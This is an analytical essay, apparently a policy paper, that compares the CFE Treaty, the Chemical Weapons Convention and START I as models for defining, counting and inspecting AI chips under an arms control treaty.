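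The artillery definition has the same structure. Its functional description covers large-calibre systems that engage ground targets mainly by indirect fire, where the crew fires in an arc at a target it usually cannot see. The minimum calibre for guns, howitzers, mortars and rocket launchers is 100 mm, which excludes the 81 and 82 mm mortars that infantry units carry in large numbers.

A further clause covers any future large-calibre direct-fire weapon with an effective secondary ability to fire indirectly. As a compromise, the negotiators agreed to exempt the Soviet army's 100 mm anti-tank gun, which could fire indirectly, though not accurately. The words "future" and "effective" excluded the gun without naming it. The clause still required the parties to count any new anti-tank gun that could also serve as artillery.

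### The Protocol on Existing Types

The *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and Equipment* (1990) avoided most potential arguments over whether particular vehicles met the definition's minimum thresholds by naming the vehicles. It lists 21 types of battle tank across the two alliances, from the Second World War T-34 to the American M-1 and the Soviet T-80, with similar lists for the other categories. All models and versions of a listed tank count as that type, so an inspector who found a T-72 with a new engine did not need to weigh it to classify it.

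Each state had to give all the others technical data and front, side and top photographs of its types of equipment when it signed the treaty. For a tank, the data covered only four items: type, national name, main gun calibre and unladen weight. The photographs had to be black and white and 13 by 18 centimetres. The vehicle had to fill at least 80 per cent of the frame's height or width, with a measuring gauge marked in half-metres beside it. Each state chose one model as the exemplar of a type and didn't have to photograph versions that looked the same from outside. Each state was responsible only for the accuracy of its own data.

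The negotiators used the definition's numerical minimums to decide which existing vehicles to list, and the White House confirms that every tank listed in 1990 met them. Once a vehicle was on the list, nobody had to apply the minimums to it again.

The definition remained necessary because no list could include vehicles that did not exist yet, and even at signing the list did not include every vehicle the treaty covered. France's VBC-90, a wheeled vehicle with a 90 mm gun, met the definition of a heavy armament combat vehicle but was not listed, because the list covered types in service with conventional armed forces and only French paramilitary forces held the VBC-90. France still had to report it in the exchange of information.

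When a state put a new type or version into service, it had to notify the others and provide the data and photographs. The American commentary for the Senate says the list then had to be updated within 60 days, but the protocol only required the parties to begin updating it in that time and set no deadline for finishing. Updates were not treaty amendments, so no parliament had to ratify them, but they went through the Joint Consultative Group, which decided by consensus.

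### Look-alikes

Armies use the same armoured hulls for many purposes. The American M113 carries infantry, but the same hull also serves as a command post, a signals vehicle, a mortar carrier and a mount for anti-tank missiles. These versions met the general definition of an armoured combat vehicle, but the negotiators called them "look-alikes" and decided not to limit them.

A look-alike has the same chassis as a personnel carrier or an infantry fighting vehicle and resembles it from outside, but it has no gun of 20 mm or more and is built or modified so that it cannot carry an infantry squad. The protocol lists 21 look-alike versions of the M113 alone. Ambulances based on personnel carriers do not count as look-alikes, because the Geneva Convention gives them special status.

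The parties had to report their look-alikes every year, although no ceiling applied to them. Otherwise, an inspector who found 60 M113s at a base that had declared 40 could not have told whether the other 20 were command posts or undeclared troop carriers. Reporting also gave the other states a record of vehicles that an army might convert into troop carriers by adding seats. The numbers were large. On 1 January 2016, Britain's Ministry of Defence (2016) declared 508 look-alikes alongside 1,244 armoured combat vehicles that were subject to the ceiling.

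The exemption covered some dangerous vehicles. Its test was based on a vehicle's guns and room for a squad, so an M113 that carried anti-tank missiles instead of infantry counted as a look-alike, even though it could destroy tanks. The negotiators put the M106, a version of the M113 with a 107 mm mortar, on the look-alike list and its mortar on the artillery list.

Inspectors could tell a look-alike from a troop carrier by looking inside. The photographs that states exchanged had to show the look-alike's interior and the feature that made it a look-alike. The *Provisions of the Protocol on Inspection* let inspectors on site have the doors or hatches opened and look in from outside. The host could cover sensitive equipment, but the inspectors had the right to establish that the vehicle couldn't carry a squad. They could bring cameras, binoculars, tape measures, flashlights and laptops, but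 needed the host's approval for anything more specialised.

It took little work to turn a Soviet MT-LB from a limited vehicle into a look-alike. The MT-LB is a light tracked vehicle that can tow guns or carry infantry, and the treaty counted it as a personnel carrier. For 40 months after the treaty took effect, its owner could convert it by removing the squad seats on the left side and welding ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. The owner could probably reverse the work with a cutting torch, but the welds were large enough to see.

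Helicopters were harder to classify. A multi-purpose attack helicopter has equipment for firing guided weapons and an integrated system for aiming them, while a combat support helicopter of the same type doesn't. Seven types, including the Soviet Mi-8 and the American OH-58, are listed in both categories. If the host declared one of these to be a support helicopter, inspectors could examine its interior. This is closer to the problem of classifying chips, because the difference was in wiring and electronics rather than the shape of the cabin, but inspectors could still look for launch controls and sighting equipment.

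### Disputes and upkeep

The type list could not settle the dispute over Soviet naval infantry and similar units, because both sides agreed that their vehicles were tanks. Disputes over the classes themselves were smaller, and the negotiators resolved several before signature with the Centauro clause and the exemption for the Soviet anti-tank gun. They also agreed not to count up to 100 Soviet Mi-24R and Mi-24K helicopters, although the Mi-24 was on the list of attack helicopters.

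Later complaints were often about reporting. The United States suspected that Armenia had not declared all its look-alikes based on the MT-LBu, a larger version of the MT-LB. This would not have directly breached a ceiling, because the treaty does not limit the number of look-alikes, but undeclared look-alikes make it harder to check the vehicles it does limit.

If a state failed to report a vehicle that looked new, any other party could raise the matter in the Joint Consultative Group or directly with the state, which then had to explain itself. If the explanation didn't satisfy the others, they could take whatever steps the treaty and international law allowed. The group could not impose a classification on the state.

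In practice, the definitions could cover new vehicles before the parties added them to the list. Britain's declaration for 2016 counted Mastiff, Viking and Warthog troop carriers. None of these was on the 1990 list, though the other parties may have formally added them by 2016. The number of Warthogs had risen from 7 to 56 in a year.

The definitions changed very little. In 1999, 30 states rewrote the treaty's ceilings in talks under the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999) altered several entries in Article II, including the area of application, but kept the definitions of tanks, armoured combat vehicles, artillery and look-alikes. The adapted treaty never took effect, but the governments negotiating it could have changed the 16.5-tonne and 75 mm minimums and kept them,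 nine years after the original treaty was signed. American officials revised their chip thresholds after only one year.

### A chip definition on the tank pattern

A treaty on AI chips could use the same structure. The draft below keeps the American figure of 4,800 TPP and adds a minimum memory bandwidth.

1. An AI accelerator is a processor package that can perform the calculations of large neural networks at high speed, has memory fast enough to keep up, and is not designed and equipped primarily to draw images on a screen. Such packages are the principal processors of data centres that train or run large AI models.
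2. AI accelerators are GPUs with a TPP of at least 4,800 and a memory bandwidth of at least 1,500 gigabytes a second. Any processor of another design that meets the other criteria is also an AI accelerator.
3. Annex A names the existing types. Every package that uses the same design of logic die as a listed type belongs to that type, unless Annex B lists it as a look-alike. The parties declare look-alikes but do not limit them.

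The sentence on other designs corresponds to the wheeled clause but omits the words "entering into service", which would have exempted every non-GPU chip already running on the day the treaty took effect. In the annex, the die takes the place of the chassis. Article II of the CFE Treaty defines 25 terms, but not "type", "model" or "version". The parties could manage without those definitions because they had a photograph of each exemplar, but chip versions often look the same.

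| Chip | Fits the function | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Logic die | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | yes | 15,824 | 3,350 | named in Annex A | limited |
| H800 | yes | 15,824 | 3,350 | same as the H100 | limited |
| H20 | yes | 2,368 | 4,000 | same as the H100 | limited, but only through the annex |
| RTX 4090 | no | 5,285 | about 1,000 | same as the L40S data-centre card | look-alike, if the L40S is listed |
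| Google TPU (Ironwood) | yes | about 36,900 | over 7,000 | Google's own | limited |

The H100 meets every condition, as the M-1 did for tanks. The H800 also meets the floors, because it differs from the H100 only in its slower links, and the draft doesn't measure link speed. Even with a floor for link speed, the draft would still cover the H800, because the chip uses the H100's die.

The H20's TPP is less than half the floor. The other parties could argue that it is an accelerator under the functional description, since Nvidia sold it for data centres and its memory is faster than the H100's, but a decision by consensus would also need the American government's agreement. Under the annex, the H20 counts as a version of the H100 because it uses the same die, unless all the parties agree to list it as a look-alike. The United States would therefore have to persuade the other states to exempt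 the chip, whereas under a threshold alone they would have to persuade the United States to add it. A company that wanted to escape the count would have to design a new die, which takes longer and costs much more than disabling circuits on a die it already makes.

Nvidia regularly designs new dies, though, so the annex would only delay this kind of evasion. A separate class for weaker accelerators, with its own lower ceiling, would help. If it covered chips with at least 1,600 TPP and the same memory floor, the H20 would fall into it on its specifications alone, as the PT-76 fell into the heavy armament class.

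The RTX 4090, a gaming card that Nvidia designed mainly to draw images, meets the TPP floor but not the memory floor. It still belongs on a look-alike list because it uses the same die as the L40S, which Nvidia sells for data centres. The L40S also falls short of the memory floor, so the parties would have to list it by name under the functional description. If they did, every RTX 4090 would count as a version of the L40S until they added the RTX 4090 to Annex B.

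The memory floor will not separate gaming cards from data-centre chips for long. Nvidia's RTX 5090, released in 2025, has a TPP of about 6,700 and a memory bandwidth of about 1,790 gigabytes a second, so it meets both floors and only the functional description excludes it. That description is harder to verify than its treaty model. An inspector can check whether a vehicle's builder equipped it to carry troops by looking for seats, but whether Nvidia designed a card "primarily" to draw images depends partly on Nvidia's intentions. American officials already use a similar phrase in their data-centre exemption.

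A definition limited to GPUs would miss Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). Google rates its Ironwood chip, announced in 2025, at 4,614 trillion operations a second in FP8, which gives a TPP of about 36,900, more than twice that of an H100. Ironwood is limited under the sentence on other designs. Google has mostly kept its TPUs in its own data centres and rented out time on them, so a definition based on sales or marketing could have missed them too. Under a treaty like the CFE, the American government would have to notify the other parties of each new TPU and supply its data when Google put it into service.

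The result is worse for an older model, the TPU v5e. It has a TPP of about 3,150 and a memory bandwidth of about 820 gigabytes a second, so it falls below both floors, yet Google links up to 256 of them to work on one task. Listing a GPU would not cover it, because it uses Google's own die. It fits the functional description, but the parties would have to agree to list it by name for it to be covered.

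### One die, several products

Nvidia used one die design for the H100, the H800 and the H20. The CFE Treaty dealt with a similar case, the British AFV 432. It lists the basic vehicle as a personnel carrier, a version with a 30 mm turret as an infantry fighting vehicle, and the command and mortar versions as look-alikes. The same hull is therefore in three legal classes, but an inspector can tell the classes apart by checking for a turret and looking through the hatch. If the inspector removed the coolers from an H100 and an H20, the two dies would look the same except for their printed markings, which an owner could change.

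To check a chip's speed, inspectors would have to power it up and run a test. They would also have to trust the server, the software and the chip's own report of its identity, all of which the inspected party might control. American rules already require laboratory tests of samples. These tests work for exports, which pass through a border, but they are harder to do with chips already running in someone else's data centre. The host might also have good reason to keep inspectors' software off its machines.

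The armoured vehicle rules depended on physical changes that take effort to reverse and leave traces. Chipmakers usually disable circuits by burning tiny fuses on the die at the factory. Nobody is publicly known to have undone this on an H20, but some manufacturers have used weaker methods. Around 2009, owners of some AMD processors found they could switch on cores that AMD had turned off. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a limit on cryptocurrency mining that depended partly on its driver, the software that operates the card. Within weeks Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that removed the limit, a change an inspector could not have seen by looking at the card.

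Chipmakers also routinely disable circuits, because large dies often have manufacturing defects and they sell many of these dies with the faulty parts switched off. The H100 uses only 132 of the 144 processing blocks on its die. Nvidia disabled more blocks to make the H20, and some of the disabled blocks may be broken while others may work. The number that could be restored may differ from chip to chip, and Nvidia is in the best position to know it.

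A chip treaty would also require parties to declare far more items than the CFE Treaty did. Britain's 508 look-alikes were a manageable addition to its annual report. Companies sell tens of millions of graphics cards a year, mostly to private buyers, and no government could report where each one is. The treaty could instead ask manufacturers to report totals by model, but inspectors would then have no declared count to compare with what they found at a particular site.

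The armoured vehicle rules would work better for chips if the look-alike test were based on missing parts instead of disabled circuits. An RTX 4090 has ordinary graphics memory chips on the circuit board around its package, while an H100 has stacks of high-bandwidth memory inside the package. An inspector can see the difference by taking off the cooler, and the stacks can't easily be added later. The gaming card would be a look-alike much as an M113 command post is, because it lacks a physical part that the limited version needs. The H20 would fail the test because it has the stacks. The parties would then have to count it with the H100 or trust Nvidia's account of what it switched off.

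## Chemical schedules and the purpose test in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The CFE Treaty's negotiators could define a tank by its weight, gun and tracks because civilians have no use for tanks, but the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had to deal with poisons that also have civilian uses. Phosgene killed more soldiers in the First World War than any other gas, and factories now use it to make plastics and pesticides. Banning phosgene would have shut those factories, while banning only phosgene shells would have let a government stockpile the gas and fill shells later.

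The convention puts the purpose test in Article II, which sets the scope of the ban, and bases declarations and routine inspections on three schedules in an annex. A chemical on no schedule is mostly exempt from those requirements but can still fall under the ban.

### The purpose test

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines a toxic chemical as one that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals "through its chemical action on life processes". Chlorine, rat poison and many medicines all fit. Every such chemical, and every precursor (an ingredient for making one), is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, and this exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".

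The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not rely on poisoning people, such as toxic rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* notes that the convention does not expressly define "chemical weapons purposes". The ban therefore covers new hostile uses of a chemical without an amendment. Tear gas is lawful when police use it on rioters but is a chemical weapon when an army uses it as a method of warfare.

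A test of intention alone would be weak, because any government can claim innocent intentions. Inspectors can check that claim against the types and quantities of chemicals held. HN2, a nitrogen mustard in Schedule 1, is also an old cancer drug, so a hospital can plausibly hold a few grams of it but could not explain a tonne.

### Three schedules and their thresholds

Under the guidelines in OPCW (2019), governments considering a chemical for Schedule 1 should consider whether anyone has developed or used it as a weapon, whether its structure closely resembles that of agents already listed, and whether it has any real civilian use. The schedule includes sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities for permitted purposes. Schedule 3 lists 17 chemicals that industry makes in bulk, including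 phosgene and hydrogen cyanide.

The quantities that trigger declarations and inspections rise with civilian use. All figures are per year.

| Chemical | Declaration above | Routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, made for research or medicine | 100 g | every declared facility |
| BZ, an incapacitating agent (Schedule 2, part A) | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Amiton and PFIB, both highly toxic (Schedule 2, part A) | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
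| Schedule 2, part B, mostly precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemical with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| All unlisted organic chemicals together | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Schedule 1 also has ceilings. A state may hold no more than one tonne of all Schedule 1 chemicals combined, a limit that Justice Canada reproduces in Canadian law. According to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, facilities outside a state's main small-scale plant may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research or medicine. Schedules 2 and 3 have no ceilings, so a company may make any amount of phosgene for sale if it declares the plant.

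The checks also become lighter from Schedule 2 to Schedule 3. According to FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the operator of a Schedule 2 plant must declare what each chemical is for, and inspectors have up to 96 hours to check its records for missing chemicals. A Schedule 3 inspection lasts at most 24 hours, and companies report output in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes, which protects commercial secrets.

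### Families, mixtures and plant sites

The schedules list ricin by name, but the entry that covers sarin describes a chemical structure. It fixes the core of the molecule and allows one side group to be any chain or ring of up to ten carbon atoms and another to be any of four small groups. OPCW guidance treats every combination of the permitted groups as listed "unless explicitly exempted". The American version of the schedules, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also writes the chip rules, labels such entries "Family" and gives sarin and soman only as examples. India's National Authority CWC's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms* lists six more families in part B of Schedule 2, one of which exempts the insecticide fonofos by name.

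The CFE Treaty's type list covered existing vehicles and later versions of them, while a chemical family also covers molecules that nobody has made. If a chemist slightly lengthens sarin's side chain, the new molecule is still a Schedule 1 chemical as soon as it is made, without a committee decision.

Companies could otherwise avoid declaring a chemical by diluting it, so the convention also has a rule for mixtures. They need not declare a low concentration unless the total weight, and the ease of recovering the chemical from the mixture, create a risk. In 2009 the member states set concentration limits for part A of Schedule 2. Mixtures containing 1 per cent or less of the chemical are exempt. Those containing between 1 and 10 per cent are exempt only if the site handles less of the chemical in a year than the inspection threshold, which applies to the weight of the chemical alone.

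The United States took more than 13 years to follow. Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2023) explains that the limit for American companies fell from 30 to 10 per cent in July 2023. It could not go lower because a 1998 American law forbids reporting requirements for Schedule 2 mixtures below 10 per cent. A plant that handled two tonnes of amiton a year in a 5 per cent mixture would have to declare it under the international guidelines but not under American rules. The bureau expected little practical effect, since the three chemicals have hardly any commercial use.

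A company could also divide its output among several plants. For Schedule 3 inspections the threshold applies to the whole plant site, so three plants on one site that each make 80 tonnes of phosgene count as 240 tonnes and can be inspected. For unlisted organic chemicals, different substances are also added together, and companies using the form in BIS (2015) must include those with phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. The Schedule 2 text is less clear, because it refers to sites with "one or more plant(s)" that exceeded the threshold, which could mean each plant or all of them together. British guidance, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), applies the thresholds to the site. A company with two plants on one site and 60 kilograms of amiton at each would have to declare it on the British reading, but might not if each plant is counted separately. The first draft of a chip treaty would need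 to settle this, along with the harder question of how to count chips spread over several sites.

### Novichok

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in the 1970s and 1980s, while diplomats were negotiating the convention. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist at the institute responsible, revealed the programme in 1992 and published structures for the agents in a book in 2008. Governments left the schedules unchanged. In 2013 the OPCW's scientific advisers reported that they had too little information to comment on whether the agents existed.

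Novichoks attack the same enzyme as sarin, but they fell outside the sarin family because a nitrogen-based group replaces one of the two side groups that define it. Those that kept the small carbon group attached directly to phosphorus were still covered by a broad Schedule 2 family. In the one that experts have generally identified as the Salisbury agent, that group is attached through oxygen instead, so it was on no schedule.

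On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, collapsed in Salisbury with his daughter Yulia. Somebody had put a nerve agent on his front door. Both survived, as did a police officer who fell ill. In April, OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical. In June, a man in nearby Amesbury gave his partner, Dawn Sturgess, a perfume bottle he had found. It contained the same agent, and she died in July. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

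The attack broke the convention even though the agent was not on the schedules, because poisoning people is not a permitted purpose. The factory might also have had to be declared. Article II's definition of a chemical weapons production facility covers equipment for making any chemical that can serve as a weapon and whose civilian use does not exceed one tonne a year, unless the plant's capacity is below one tonne. Routine checks had a gap, however, because no threshold in the schedules required a laboratory to report making the agent.

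Article XV offers two ways to change the convention, which US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article XV Amendments* sets out in full. A formal amendment needs a majority of all member states at a special conference, with no state voting against, and then ratification by every state that voted for it. Changes to the list of chemicals follow a quicker procedure:

1. A member state sends a proposal to the Director-General, who has 60 days to evaluate it.
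2. The Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, recommends adoption or rejection within 90 days.
3. If the Council recommends adoption and no state objects within 90 days, the change passes without a vote.
4. If any state objects, the full Conference of member states decides at its next session.
5. The change takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it, unless the Council recommends or the Conference sets another period.

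In October 2018, the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding two Novichok families to the schedules. Russia responded with its own proposal, covering five groups of chemicals. The Council recommended the three countries' proposal in January 2019 but could not agree on the Russian one in February. Russia's objection to the first proposal then sent it to the Conference. Russia later dropped its fifth group, and in November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020 and were the first to the schedules since the convention came into force.

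OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* now has four more entries, 13 to 16. The first two are broad families of Novichok agents, in which several side groups may have up to ten carbon atoms. Entry 15 is a single related substance, and entry 16 covers carbamate nerve agents, which contain no phosphorus.

Russia's objection delayed the change, which would otherwise have taken effect around October 2019, by about eight months. The delay could not have been much longer, because the Conference can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority of the states voting if it fails to reach consensus. By contrast, one state could indefinitely block a change to the CFE Treaty's type list, just as one state can block a new entry on the Wassenaar lists.

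The procedure still took 20 months from proposal to effect, even though the agents' structures had been in a published book for a decade. Nvidia, by contrast, offered the A800 within weeks of the first American chip rule. A chip treaty could borrow the principle that silence means consent, but it would need much shorter periods, or entries covering chip families broad enough that governments seldom had to use the procedure.

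### Chlorine in Syria

Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed hundreds of people. It gave up a declared chemical stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes. In spring 2014, reports emerged that helicopters were dropping chlorine on villages.

Chlorine is not on any of the Convention's schedules. Industry makes tens of millions of tonnes of it a year for uses including plastics and water treatment. The rules for other chemical plants don't cover it either, because they apply only to carbon compounds. Under Article II, however, a cylinder of chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone intends to use it to attack a town. A joint OPCW and United Nations investigation concluded in 2016 that Syrian government forces had used chlorine as a weapon in 2014 and 2015. OPCW investigators later attributed further chlorine attacks to them, including one at Douma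 in 2018 that killed 43 people.

The organisation was better able to investigate the attacks than to respond to them. Its investigators found that the Syrian air force had used sarin on 24 and 30 March 2017 and chlorine on 25 March. According to HSToday, the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare where it had developed and produced the weapons. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights.

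So the purpose test gave investigators a clear legal basis, and no state could plead that chlorine was unlisted, but it gave no advance warning. A government that buys chlorine for its waterworks holds the same substance before and after it decides to bomb a village, and nobody inspects the waterworks. The convention does allow a challenge inspection when a member suspects a violation. Any member can request one at 12 hours' notice, and the inspected state cannot refuse (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). No member has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, attribute the general reluctance to violators' great-power patrons. They propose that under an AI treaty, unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation.

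### Three tiers of chips

A chip treaty modeled on these schedules would sort hardware by capability and civilian use. The most dangerous chemicals usually have little civilian use; nerve agents, for example, have almost no market. The most capable AI chips, however, are also the ones companies most want to buy, so a national ceiling like the one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals would be very hard to negotiate. The top tier would have to rely on declaration and inspection instead.

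The draft below describes families by structure. Its thresholds are illustrative, starting from the 16 H100-equivalents in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft and copying the factor of ten between the declaration and inspection thresholds in Schedule 2.

| Tier | Family | Examples | Site declares above | Inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | any package that joins a logic die to high-bandwidth memory | H100, H800, H20, Ironwood, TPU v5e | 1.6 H100-equivalents | 16 |
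| 2 | any other processor of at least 1,600 TPP that its maker sells for servers | L20, L40S | 16 | 160 |
| 3 | any remaining processor of at least 1,600 TPP | RTX 4090, RTX 5090 | 160 | 1,600 |

The first family covers the H20 no matter which circuits Nvidia has disabled, because disabling them does not remove the memory stacks. It also covers Google's TPU v5e, which fell below both minimums in the draft modelled on the tank definition. Nvidia's data-centre chip for next year would be covered on release unless Nvidia changed the design substantially. Tier 3 would not affect gamers, because owners would have to declare their RTX 4090s only if they had more than 479 on one site.

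A structural family will include some chips by accident. AMD's Radeon VII, a 2019 gaming card, has high-bandwidth memory, so the parties would have to exempt it by name, as the chemical negotiators exempted fonofos. A family can also miss a chip that does the same job by other means, as the sarin family missed Novichok. The American company Cerebras makes a processor from an entire silicon wafer and keeps its data in memory on the wafer instead of in separate stacks. By the company's own figure, one of these processors is about 126 times as fast as an H100. The processor would fall into tier 2, and if that tier counted packages instead of H100-equivalents, an owner could build a very large cluster with a few dozen of them.

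The mixture rule also has a counterpart. A phone's small AI processor shares a die with other components, so nobody could recover it for use in a cluster, but a technician can remove the H100s from an eight-chip server. American officials applied this reasoning when they refused to exempt ordinary computers that contained a covered chip. A treaty could use the convention's own terms and base the test on how easily the chips can be recovered and how much total computing power a buyer could recover.

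A purpose test would supplement the tiers by covering hardware that is on no list. One version might read: "Any set of processors is a prohibited training system unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, and the types, number and connections of the processors are consistent with that purpose." The prohibited purpose would be training a model above an agreed size. I added "connections" to the convention's "types and quantities" because wiring is better evidence of a cluster's use than the chips are.

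The clause on connections would matter most for a warehouse of 20,000 gaming cards whose owner claimed to be rendering films. Film frames can be rendered separately, so the cards would need to exchange little data, and fast links between them would be inconsistent with the claim.

### Judging what a chip is for

The quantity half of the test works well on organisations with modest computing needs. Suppose a bank declares 10,000 H100s for a customer chatbot. If a million customers each receive 1,000 tokens a day, the chatbot produces a billion tokens a day, or about 11,600 a second. An H100 running a model with 70 billion one-byte weights could plausibly produce 1,000 tokens a second by serving about 20 users at once, using about 7 per cent of its peak arithmetic rate. Twelve chips would cover the average load, and 120 would cover a peak ten times as high. Inspectors could reasonably ask why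 the bank has more than 80 times that number.

A company with hundreds of millions of users passes by the same calculation, because it needs a vast number of chips to serve them. Those chips can also train a new model. Their type and quantity both fit the permitted purpose, so the test is least informative about the companies most able to break the rule.

Thiodiglycol, a Schedule 2 chemical, is an ingredient of both ink and mustard gas. A factory that turns it into ink uses it up, so inspectors can compare what came in with what went out and look for a shortfall. Chip inspectors can't do the same, because running a job doesn't use up a chip. The nearest equivalent would be an account of chip-hours, the time each chip spent on each job.

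Such an account would have to be very accurate. Ten thousand H100s running all year provide 87.6 million chip-hours. A training run of 10²⁵ operations, the size at which European Union law presumes that a model poses systemic risk, takes about 7 million chip-hours if the chips reach 40 per cent of their peak FP16 speed. The operator, who keeps the logs, could hide such a run by mislabelling 8 per cent of the year's work.

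Inspectors could look for physical signs instead. Thousands of chips training one model exchange results constantly, and their power use tends to rise and fall together, while a chatbot's work usually stays within one server or rack. The signs are less clear for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer adjusts its weights based on the results, because much of that computing is text generation, the same work a chatbot does. Judging such cases takes expertise that inspectorates would struggle to hire. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers in frontier AI at $500,000 to $3 million.

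### Whether AI is too general to count

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that applying arms control to AI is a category error, because arms control counts and caps weapons, while AI is a general-purpose capability, closer to an industrial base than to a missile. In one day, the same model can write a legal brief, write a phishing campaign and help design a protein, "with no inspectable change in inventory". They also expect China to sign an agreement and cheat, while American courts would hold American companies to it.

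Chemistry, like AI, is a general-purpose technology, and the convention covers the chemical industry without capping its output. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules for plants that make only organic chemicals not on the convention's schedules, such as solvents, dyes or drugs. A site that makes more than 200 tonnes of these a year must appear on a national list and may be inspected. The inspectors check that the declaration is accurate and, above all, that nobody is making a Schedule 1 chemical there. The owner may make anything else in any amount. An AI agreement could likewise leave the uses of models unrestricted and verify only that declared data centres were not training beyond the limit.

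That answers the claim that an arms control treaty cannot cover a general-purpose industry, but it does not settle the point about inventory. Inspectors at a chemical plant can take samples, and a forbidden substance is physically different from a permitted one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who favour an AI inspectorate modelled partly on the OPCW, concede that "Sarin has no civilian use", whereas a GPU cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. They add that the convention's inspection procedures have lasted since 1997 because chemical weapons have barely changed, while AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

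Instead of a treaty, Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to use strict export controls to deny China advanced chips, cloud access and chipmaking tools. Officials would still have to define which chips the controls cover. Dodge and Hochberg also describe how badly the present controls leak, citing three men charged in Singapore with fraud over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips. Their strongest argument against a treaty concerns cheating, and the Syrian record supports it.

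AI chips may be easier to inspect than chemicals because there are fewer sites to visit. FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* limits inspections of Schedule 3 and unlisted-chemical sites in any one country to three plus 5 per cent of the declared sites, with a maximum of 20 a year. In a country with 1,000 such sites, inspectors can therefore visit at most 2 per cent of them annually. Large AI data centres probably number in the hundreds worldwide, so inspectors could visit every one each year or station someone at each permanently.

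## How the START treaties assigned warheads to missiles and bombers

A threshold in H100-equivalents works only if the parties agree how much each chip model adds to the total. American and Soviet negotiators had to settle the same question for nuclear missiles in the 1980s. Two long-range missiles that look identical can carry different numbers of warheads, hidden under the cover at the tip. Each side could count the other's silos, submarines and bombers by satellite, but not the warheads they carried. START I therefore attributed an agreed number of warheads to each type of missile and bomber. Each side's total was found by multiplying that number by the launchers or bombers of that type in service, then adding the results for all types.

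An official American commentary, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, describes a START I "warhead" as a unit of account, not a physical object. Counted this way, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271. The treaty required each country to reduce its total to 6,000 within seven years of the treaty taking effect.

### From launchers to warheads

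The US State Department's *START Treaty* reproduces Article III, which counted each deployed missile and its launcher together as one unit, and each heavy bomber as one unit. The parties treated every launcher in service as if it held a missile, so neither could lower its total by leaving silos empty. A missile removed for repair but kept at the base still counted as being in its silo, so it was not counted twice.

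Under these rules, a launcher could still count toward a country's warhead total long after it stopped carrying nuclear weapons. The United States converted four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but left their missile compartments in place. According to the Congressional Research Service, each submarine still counted as 24 Trident missiles with 8 warheads apiece, so the four added 768 nonexistent warheads to the American total.

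For missile types that existed when the treaty was signed, a database attached to the treaty assigned each type a number of warheads, usually the largest number with which its owner had tested it. The owner could not then test or deploy that type with more. The other side could check this by watching flight tests, which are much harder to hide than a change to the warheads on a missile in its silo.

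For a new type of missile, the number of warheads assigned was the largest number of re-entry vehicles its owner had tested on it. (A re-entry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere.) A state might have tried to hide a missile's capacity by releasing only some of its re-entry vehicles in a test, so the parties also counted release manoeuvres that dropped nothing. A missile that dropped six re-entry vehicles and then made two more release manoeuvres without dropping anything counted as having eight warheads.

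A state could also test a large missile with very few warheads and add more later. To prevent this, the negotiators set a minimum warhead count based on throw-weight, roughly the weight a missile can deliver. The minimum was 40 per cent of the throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest re-entry vehicle tested on the missile, rounded down. Suppose a new missile had a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and its lightest re-entry vehicle weighed 180 kilograms. Forty per cent of the throw-weight is 1,600 kilograms, which divided by 180 is 8.9, so the missile would count as at least eight warheads even if its owner had tested it with four. The rule did not apply automatically to a missile with a fundamentally new kind of front section. The parties' joint commission had to decide those cases, and each side could have no more than two such missile types.

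### Lowering a missile's number

Both sides wanted some credit for removing warheads from existing missiles, which negotiators called downloading. But a state could put the warheads back in a crisis, so START I allowed only limited downloading:

- Each side could take at most 1,250 warheads off its count in this way.
- The United States could download the Minuteman III and up to two other types. The Soviet Union could claim four warheads for each deployed SS-N-18, a submarine missile, and download up to two other types.
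- Reductions on those other types could not exceed 500 warheads for each side, or four on any one missile.
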